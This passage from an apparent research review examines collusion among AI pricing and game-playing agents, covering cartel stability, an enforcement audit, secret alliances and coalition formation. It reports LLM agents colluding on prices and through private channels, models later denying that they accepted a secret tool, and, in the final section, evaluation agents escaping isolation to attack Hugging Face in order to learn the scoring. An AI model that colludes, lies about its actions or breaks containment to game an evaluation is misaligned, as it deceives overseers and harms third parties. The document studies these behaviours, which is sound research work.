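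The different-sized models kept prices high but took more than twice as long to settle. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* attributes this to the larger model leading with a fairly steady price while the smaller one experimented and then moved towards it. In the run reported, the larger model later charged 1.75 while the smaller stayed between 1.80 and 1.85. If the smaller model charged 1.80, the larger one gained about 5% by undercutting it, and the smaller lost about 8%. The arrangement lasted because the smaller model did not retaliate against a small price cut, not because the larger model was deterred from making one.

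The Q-learners had trained against each other before they met a language model. The mixed pairs never met the condition for ending a run early, and Keppo and his co-authors conclude that mixing algorithms prevents sustained collusion. But the condition requires the two prices to stay close together, so a Q-learner that jumps between prices can fail it at any price level. In the pair with the adaptive Q-learner, the lower of the two final prices was 8% above the competitive level, compared with 7% for agents with unequal data.

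### More sellers

Keppo and his co-authors also tested three, four and five patient agents. They reported prices 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, so the table instead uses the competitive price for each number of sellers, calculated from their demand formula.

| Sellers | Competitive price | Full-cartel price | Agents' price | Rise over the competitive price |
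|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 (lowest price only) | 15% |

Adding a fourth and fifth seller lowered prices. It also slowed coordination, which took 208 rounds with three sellers and 542 with four. Five sellers never kept their prices close together long enough to end a run, but even the lowest of their five final prices was well above the competitive level.

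A smaller set of tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini gave more extreme results. Two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, 57% above the competitive price. Prices were 36% above the competitive level when the agents differed in patience and 42% above it when they had unequal data. But 2.31 is far above the monopoly price, so two firms that both charge it earn only about 0.24 each, barely more than under competition. Two firms that charge 2.00, roughly the average price with unequal patience, earn 0.33 each. Unequal patience therefore probably raised the GPT-5-mini agents' profits even though it lowered their prices. Agents instructed to avoid collusion cut prices almost to cost in three of the four pairings and to slightly below the competitive level in the fourth.

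None of these tests forced an agent to cheat or let a subgroup act together, so they show which markets had high prices but not which agreements would survive a breach.

### An audit of enforcement

Tran and Yu designed an audit to find out whether anyone punishes a cheat. It works as follows:

1. Let two agents set prices for a while, then make two copies of the market. Each copy includes the agents' histories, their notes and the random draws still to come.
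2. In one copy, force one agent to cut its price for a single period, either by 10% or to the price that earns it the most that period. Leave the other copy alone.
3. Let both copies continue for several periods and compare them. Suppose both agents were charging 1.81 and the cheat drops to 1.63. If its rival then charges 1.63 in the altered copy and still 1.81 in the other, it has matched the cut in full.
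4. Check whether the rival cut its price by more than a firm maximising current profit would, and whether the cheat lost money overall. The agreement is enforced if both are true.

The shared random draws matter because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. When Tran and Yu ran the copies without cheating, models on their own computers gave the same answers in 94% to 98% of cases. Models they reached through OpenAI's service did so in only 23% to 45% of cases, so those results are noisier.

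The audit also includes placebo agents that have no reason to punish, such as those told that only the current period counts. If they seem to collude, something other than a threat must explain their prices. Another check multiplies all money amounts by ten. An agent that understands its market would scale up its price to match, while one that follows a fixed rule might not.

Positive controls test whether the audit detects punishment that is known to exist. Tran and Yu told agents based on the model Qwen3-8B to hold the monopoly price and answer any price cut with a period at the competitive price. These agents answered a cheating price cut with one 1.72 times as large, and cheating lost money. Q-learning agents, which earlier experiments had shown to punish cheating, answered with a cut 1.3 times as large.

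### Habit, deterrence and enforcement

Tran and Yu then trained Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, to set prices. During training, the model tried several prices in the same situation and became more likely to choose those that led to higher profit over the following periods. Tran and Yu varied the rival that the model trained against, then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself and ran the audit.

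When trained against its own copy, the agent learned to charge its cost plus 0.50, which happens to be close to the competitive price. It ignored price cuts. When all money amounts rose tenfold, it still added 0.50, although the competitive markup was now 4.73. The agent was following a fixed rule, and such rules can also produce high profits. In a simulated asset market, the same kind of training led agents to a fixed rule that earned as much as a cartel, and neither agent reacted when the other cheated.

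The agent was trained against a rival that copied its last price, and it learned that any price cut would soon cost it money. When paired with a copy of itself, it charged 2.00, twice its cost, and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. But neither copy responded when the other cut its price by 10%, so the cut went unpunished and gained the cheater 39% of one period's competitive profit. The result was the same in all three training runs.

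The agent learned to match price cuts when it was trained against a rival that charged the monopoly price but undercut it by 10% to 25% in about half the periods. When paired with a copy of itself, the agent again charged 2.00 and earned almost the same profit as the deterred pair. In the first training run, a copy matched a 10% cut in full, and the cheater lost 18% of one period's competitive profit.

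The two high-priced pairs look the same until an agent cheats. A forced price cut can then identify enforcement, but it cannot distinguish habit from deterrence, because neither produces an immediate response. Tran and Yu could distinguish them because they had controlled the training. When they rewarded the agent only for current profit, it undercut the copying rival down to the competitive price. The high price had therefore depended on the expected response to a cut.

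| What keeps the price high | Response to a cheat | Does a substantial cut pay? | What could end the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | None | Yes | A rival that tries undercutting |
| Deterrence | None | Yes | The same, or an agent's discovery that nobody punishes |
| Enforcement | A matching cut or a price war | No | Cuts too small, too hidden or too well coordinated to punish |

The last column is an inference, because the trained agents had stopped learning. It suggests that a high price based on habit or deterrence may last a long time among copies of one program, then fail when a single competitor installs different software. In a pair with only one enforcer, the enforcer's responses would deter the other agent, but nothing would deter the enforcer.

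The prices in the three-seller test do not show which of these was responsible. A full cartel would charge exactly 2.00, but 2.00 is also a round number and twice the agents' cost.

### How strong the learned enforcement is

Prices stayed high in seven of the nine runs with the cheating rival, but enforcement appeared in only four of those seven, and in two of the four only by a narrow margin. In the other three, the copies merely passed a 10% cut back and forth, so cheating was profitable. In the remaining two runs, the copies undercut each other into a price war.

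Even where the copies enforced their high price, cuts of up to 5% were profitable, though a cut of 20% lost money. The small cuts were profitable because a price of 2.00 is slightly above the monopoly level, so both firms earn more if one drops to 1.90 and the other matches it.

The agents also failed to discover a stronger punishment than matching the rival's price. A low enough price would have stopped the rival from cheating for ten periods, and an agent using it would have earned about 5% more than one that only matched. But each agent tried it 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to cheating, too rarely to learn from. Matching was easier to find because the rival's last price was already in the prompt.

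When Tran and Yu inserted the price war into one response in ten during training, all four agents learned to use it, but mostly in the situations where they had practised it. At the price each had settled on with copies of itself, only one of the four answered a 10% cut with a price war. Theories of repeated agreements assume that agents can carry out a planned punishment after any breach, even one they have never seen, but these agents mostly could not.

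High prices were also sensitive to the prompt. When Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34", twelve of the nineteen trained Qwen3-0.6B agents they tested adopted that price, which is below the competitive level, and kept it. An owner who added such a line could therefore end the high prices by accident.

### Agents that had only a prompt

Most firms that use a language model would give it instructions rather than train it themselves. Tran and Yu tested nine pricing agents of this kind and found that only one, GPT-5.2 with the instructions of Fish and colleagues, punished a rival for cutting its price. It matched a 10% cut in full, whereas a firm maximising current profit would have matched 37% of it. A version told to care only about the current period did not respond this way.

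GPT-5.2 still reached cartel-like prices and profits in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. Being able to punish cheating does not guarantee that two agents will find a profitable price to defend. These sessions lasted 100 periods instead of 300, and prices were still falling at the end of two of them, so longer sessions might have given different results. The estimates were also too noisy to show whether cheating was profitable, and the finding that agents punished cheating is based on the size of their response.

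Several of the other prompted agents charged high prices for reasons unrelated to their rivals. Tran and Yu used their own prompt to test six open models, one of them in two versions. In six of the seven cases, changing the currency unit shifted the price relative to the competitive and monopoly levels. This would not happen in any equilibrium, collusive or competitive.

The agents' writing also predicted their actions poorly. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, and open models did so in up to 16%, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. This weakens the case for inferring punishment from written plans, but it does not settle the question for the GPT-4 agents in the original experiment, because Tran and Yu did not audit that model.

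### Why two firms are too few

All of Tran and Yu's pricing tests have two firms, so they cannot test a subgroup larger than one, a limit they share with most of the Q-learning experiments. Only one firm is left after a breach, so the tests also cannot show whether the remaining members of a larger group would stay together, or whether they could punish one cheat and spare another.

The learned responses also do not extend to larger markets in an obvious way. An agent that copies its only rival's last price might, if it had two rivals, copy the lower price, the average, or the price of whichever firm it treats as the leader.

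In the three-firm cartel described earlier, a firm that cheats alone by charging 1.62 earns 0.374 for one period instead of 0.25. If the others then match this price and all three stay there, each earns 0.193, and three periods of this are enough to cancel the cheat's gain. Two firms that cheat together at 1.80 earn 0.276 each. If the third matches them, each firm earns 0.232, and two periods are enough to cancel the pair's gain. Agents that copy the lowest price could therefore deter cheating by a pair more easily than cheating by one firm.

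If agents copy the average of their rivals' prices, one firm's cut to 1.62 lowers the average that each of the other two sees to only 1.81, so they respond half as much. When two firms cut to 1.80, the third sees both cuts and responds in full. An agent could also follow a leader that belongs to the cheating pair. A two-firm audit cannot distinguish these rules because they are identical when there is only one rival.

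The copying method in Tran and Yu's audit would work with more agents. An experimenter could make two identical copies of a three-agent market, have two agents cheat or secede together in only one of them, and compare the results. For secession, a market where firms choose quantities would be the harder test, because leaving the collusive group can be profitable there.

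## Experiments in which language-model agents form and break groups

In experiments with more than two agents, a group can lose a member and continue. Researchers have mostly used such experiments to test whether groups form, and have seldom measured what members would gain by leaving, alone or together.

### Broken promises in Diplomacy

Before language-model agents were common, researchers at DeepMind studied broken agreements in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. The players negotiate and then all move at once, and the rules do not oblige anyone to keep a promise. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) gave game-playing programs, which were not language models, a way to agree on contracts about their next moves. The programs compared possible contracts by simulating how the game might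 continue under each one. Programs that could make contracts did better than programs that could not.

Programs that always kept their contracts were easy to exploit. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, describe a contract-breaker that chooses its best move assuming its partner will keep the contract. A firm in the six-firm cartel makes the same calculation when it raises its output from 1/12 to 7/24.

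To defend against broken contracts, some programs stopped negotiating with any player that had broken one with them. Others went further and tried to reduce the offender's chances for the rest of the game. Both defences cut the gain from breaking contracts, and active sanctions worked better.

The hardest test was a contract-breaker that adapted to these sanctions over many games. It learned to break a contract only when the immediate gain was large and its partner could do little in return. It kept more than 99.7% of its contracts and broke the others late in the game, yet it finished slightly ahead of the programs that sanctioned it. Sanctions therefore made cheating rare without removing the advantage of a well-timed breach. The timing fits the theory of agreements with a known end, where the threat of punishment weakens as the end approaches.

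Sanctions also harm the program that imposes them, so it may do better not to punish a breach. Bachrach and Kramár warn that unpunished breaches could gradually erode cooperation. A cartel has the same problem when its members would rather forgive a cheat than fight a price war.

The contracts covered only the next moves, so a program could leave a partnership openly by not renewing the contract. But each contract bound only two programs, so the study cannot show whether several members of a larger alliance would gain by breaking away together.

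### A private channel inside a team

Agents that work for the same owner can also collude, if some of them pursue their own goal at the team's expense. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of tests for such collusion. In one test, six language-model agents divide up software tasks. Each agent has its own skills and working hours, and claims at most one task. The team earns points for each task it covers, with more for urgent ones. It loses points when a task suits an agent badly or when two agents claim the same task.

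The agents first discuss their plans on a channel that everyone can read. In the main experiment, two agents chosen at random also get a private channel, without any suggestion that they should use it against the others. The two agents stay in the team and keep working on its tasks, so the experiment resembles secret defection by a subgroup more than secession.

Nakamura and colleagues measure what the agents do by their regret, which is the reward an agent missed by not making its best choice. Let rᵢ be the part of the team's reward credited to agent i, and let x be the choices that all the agents made. Then

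regretᵢ = (the highest rᵢ that i could reach by changing only its own choice) − rᵢ(x).

The pair's "coalition advantage" is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the pair. It is positive when the pair came closer to their best choices than the other agents did to theirs. Another language model reads the messages and rates the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5. On a sample of 36 transcripts, its ratings agreed with the consensus of human readers about as closely as a single human reader's ratings did.

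Regret in this sense is what one agent could gain by deviating alone, so it does not measure what two agents could gain by changing their choices together.

It would also be a poor measure of a cartel, because a cartel whose members resist a temptation to cheat scores worse than no cartel at all. In the six-firm Cournot market, each member of the five-firm cartel earns 1/45 but could earn 1/25 by choosing its own best output, so its regret is about 0.018. The outsider is already producing its best output and has no regret. The coalition advantage is therefore −0.018, although the five members earn more than they would under competition. The measure suits the software tasks better, because a group gains there mainly by securing the best tasks for its own members.

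Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models. In 11 of them, the pair's advantage was higher with the private channel than without it. This is weak evidence, because 11 or more would rise about a third of the time if the channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to go either way. Averaged over all the models, the advantage rose by 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19), so the channel had no reliable effect on the agents' choices. It did clearly change what they wrote, raising the rating of their messages by 0.51 (0.35 to 0.71).

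GPT-4.1-mini may be an exception. Over 50 repetitions, its advantage rose by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. However, Nakamura and colleagues chose this model for the longer test because it had already shown a large effect. A private channel also gives two agents more opportunity to talk, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication.

The gap between the agents' words and actions narrowed when the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward. The pair's advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models, and the rating of its messages rose by at least one point in 15. But agents that tried to collude were not always good at it. Pairs using Kimi-K2 gained little even when they chose their tasks first, because they passed over better ones. Some pairs tried to steer their teammates by claiming authority or offering favours. In the worst cases,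 this multiplied the pair's own regret by more than 2.6, because both partners went for the same attractive task. Nakamura and colleagues call it "collusion on paper" when agents plan to collude but then choose otherwise.

A group's success also depended on what its members controlled. In a simulated hospital network, groups that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually achieved their aim, but groups of ordinary departments often could not.

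The experimenters fixed which agents were in the pair. Either agent could ignore the private channel, but the results do not include the reward for doing so. A pair is also too small for a subgroup to leave it.

### Joining a secret alliance

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, let agents decide whether to form an alliance. Four agents play a game, and one receives an offer of a secret tool, which is either a private channel or a set of hints on how two partners can beat the others. If that agent accepts, it names a partner, and the tool works only if the partner also agrees. In the basic offer, the agent learns that the tool is secret and unfair to the other players.

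Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused, but both often accepted when a neutral description left out the unfairness. The table gives results for these two and three others, with the channel first and the hints second.

| Model | Accepts when told the tool is unfair | Alliance forms | Accepts under neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
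| GPT-4.1 | 100%, 100% | 30%, 3% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100%, 100% | 23%, 5% | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100%, 98% | 99%, 97% | 100%, 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 58%, 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 49% |

The second column of figures is lower for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 because of the partner they chose. When they accepted the hints, GPT-4.1 named Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 97% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 95%, and Claude always declined. As with scapegoat punishments, one refusal was enough to stop the group. This protection may be weaker in practice, because the proposal lapsed after a single refusal here, and an agent that could ask again might find a more willing partner.

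Some models chose partners quite consistently. Gemini 2.5 Flash named GPT-4.1 in 99% of the hint offers it accepted. Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, divided its choices mainly between two partners. The offers were separate, so these figures measure how regularly a model picks the same partner, not whether it would stay with that partner after a better offer.

Zeng and Rudzicz also repeated the channel offer ten times within one conversation. Without further pressure, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 always accepted, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. When each new offer came with a stronger ethical objection, GPT-4.1's acceptance fell to 40%, while Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 still always accepted. The threat of a penalty affected small models. Mistral-7B accepted the channel 81% of the time when the offer raised ethical concerns, and 42% when it also mentioned consequences such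 as disqualification.

### What an ally would lose by leaving

Zeng and Rudzicz tested how much alliances help players by having four small open models play two games. One was Liar's Bar, a card game in which players place cards face down and may lie about them. Only the next player can challenge a claim. A player who is caught lying or challenges an honest claim risks elimination.

After two partners gained a private channel, their rate of challenging fell from 98% to 31%, and each partner's average score rose from about 10 points a game to about 32. The other two players stayed at about 3. In 74% of the private messages the partners agreed not to challenge each other, and in 80% they revealed their cards.

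Such openness makes betrayal easy, because an ally that knows its partner's cards can challenge the partner's lies without risk. A successful challenge earns 2 points, and it may bring a few more if it eliminates the partner. But each ally was earning about 21 points more per game than before the alliance. If betrayal ended the alliance, the betrayer would lose far more in the next game than it had gained. The experiment did not force an ally to betray its partner, so it is unknown whether the partner would have ended the alliance in response.

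The incentives were different in Cleanup, a game in which players collect apples that stop growing if nobody cleans the river. Two allies with a private channel averaged 5.9 points a game, almost exactly what the same two models earned over the same games without any tool. The alliance mainly hurt the two outsiders, whose average fell from 5.5 to 0.3. An ally that left would have lost almost nothing if all four players had gone back to playing separately, but it might have fallen to an outsider's score if its former partner had recruited someone else. The risk of being left out can therefore hold an alliance together even when it earns its members nothing extra.

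In these games, the allies had no procedure for leaving. But Zeng and Rudzicz let four newer models keep or disable a tool they had accepted under neutral wording, then asked each model to report publicly whether it had accepted the tool. In 72 of 456 cases the model denied accepting it, and in 65 of those 72 it had kept the tool. Almost all the denials came when the observer could see only the public report, not the record of the earlier decision.

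Disabling the tool did not erase the earlier acceptance, so a model could not avoid a penalty by leaving. Agents could leave, but the experiment did not measure any reward for doing so. Each agent also decided individually, so several allies could not leave together.

### Groups that agents can leave

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied six agents that divided themselves into groups and could move freely between them. Two agents came from each of the GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 model families, and each agent had a score from 0 to 1 in mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. The agents formed groups to answer questions, not to collude, but the study's formal tests of stability were similar to those for cartels.

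For a group of k agents, take the best member's score in each of the three skills and let c be the average of these scores. The group is worth

v = c − 0.15 k^1.3,

and each member receives v/k. The second term represents the cost of coordination, which grows faster than the size of the group. Guo and colleagues define three kinds of stability:

- A division into groups is Nash-stable if no agent prefers to join another group or work alone, whether or not the other group would welcome it.
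- It is individually stable if no agent can gain by moving without making someone in the group it joins worse off.
- It is core-stable if no set of agents can form a group of its own in which all of them are better off.

An agent in this model cares only about who is in its own group, whereas the profit of a firm that leaves a cartel depends on whether the remaining firms stay together. Leaving out this dependence makes stability easier to analyse but limits how far the results apply to markets.

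Guo and colleagues prove that a Nash-stable division exists if every move that benefits an agent also raises the total value of all the groups, and if the agents can tell a better group from a worse one. The total cannot rise forever, so the moves must eventually stop. If any two different payoffs are at least d apart, the agents' errors in judging value must be smaller than d/2.

The agents in the experiment did not meet this last condition. Guo and colleagues estimated d/2 at about 0.04 and the agents' errors at between 0.14 and 0.22. They therefore derived a second result, which relies on how consistently an agent gives the same answer to the same question. With 86% consistency on five difficult choices, 98% on ten easy ones, and a 90% chance that consistent agents reach a stable division, the probability of stability is at least

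0.86⁵ × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.90 ≈ 0.35.

The 90% comes from the experiment. Replacing it with the theory's lower bound for that factor, about 0.38, reduces the guarantee to about 0.14. The calculation also assumes that the agents choose independently.

In each of 2,400 episodes, agents could change groups one at a time for up to 30 rounds. When agents were simply asked for their preferences, 42% of episodes ended in a Nash-stable division. Asking them to reason step by step raised this to 58%. A prompt that led them through each group's skills, value and coordination costs raised it to 73% and made their answers more consistent.

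These rates describe the agents' stated preferences, which did not always match the choices with the highest payoff. Using the study's formula and skill scores, we calculate that each agent's payoff is between 0.51 and 0.57 when it works alone, at most 0.19 in a pair, and less in larger groups. An agent in any group would therefore increase its payoff by leaving to work alone, and the only stable division under these payoffs is all six agents working alone. Yet in one episode that ended as stable, a GPT-4 agent working alone joined two others, which by the formula reduced its payoff from 0.57 to about 0.04.

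The formula may overstate the downside of working together. Groups drawn from all three model families answered 81% of the questions correctly, compared with 68% to 76% when all six agents used the same model. An agent's stated preference also matters in its own right, because the agent acts on it. But a group may stay together only because its members have misjudged what they could earn elsewhere. Such a group would be as fragile as a high price that rests on habit, because an agent that worked out its true payoff would leave.

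The experiment also did not test departures by groups. Agents moved one at a time, and in the final check each agent was asked only about its own move. Six agents can form 57 groups of two or more, so researchers could also ask the members of each possible group whether they would all prefer it to their current arrangement.

### Markets with messages and penalties

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) used language-model agents as sellers in simulated double auctions, where buyers and sellers post offers and trade when two offers match. The sellers colluded more when they could message one another instead of having to infer one another's intentions from prices. Their tendency to collude also varied with the model, oversight and urgent demands from an authority figure.

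A seller in such an auction can abandon an agreement, alone or with others, by lowering its asking price. The profit from doing so depends on how many extra sales the lower price brings and how the other sellers respond. Comparing markets with and without messages does not measure either. Messages could also help a subgroup arrange the secret payments that, in theory, make joint cheating harder to deter.

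Other researchers have tried to break up collusion with outside penalties. *Institutional AI*, a 2026 study, compared three versions of a Cournot market run by pairs of language-model agents. The first had no rules against collusion, the second prohibited it in the agents' instructions, and the third had public rules that specified penalties, which a separate program applied when it found evidence of coordination. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules and in 5.6% of runs with enforced penalties. The written prohibition alone did not reliably reduce collusion.

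In the six-firm market, a fine can break the cartel even if it leaves collusion profitable. Suppose each firm expects to pay a fine of f in every period in which the cartel operates, including the period in which it cheats. The gain from cheating is still 25/576, but the loss in each later period falls from 25/1176 to 25/1176 − f, because a firm that goes back to competition no longer pays the fine. With a discount factor of 0.95, cheating becomes worthwhile once f exceeds about 0.019, or 89% of the extra profit that the cartel brings. If the firms are less patient, a smaller fine is enough. With a discount factor of 0.7, the threshold is only 0.0027, or an eighth of the extra profit.

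This calculation covers only one firm cheating, and the experiment could not test a group leaving because each market had only two firms. A lower rate of collusion could also mean either that the penalties broke agreements or that they kept the agents from reaching them. With three or more sellers, researchers could record who left first and whether the others kept colluding.

### The attack on Hugging Face

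In July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have been working in isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. The other 500 or so may have objected, never seen the relevant messages, or been busy with something else, so they can't all be counted as refusals. The 700 would also include any agents that joined and later withdrew. To measure the incentive to defect, we would need to know what each agent expected to gain by joining, staying out, or leaving partway through.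 Even an agent with no objection to the attack may have done better by staying out. If the attackers shared what they learned on the board, it could have used that information without taking part, much as a firm outside a cartel benefits from the high price.
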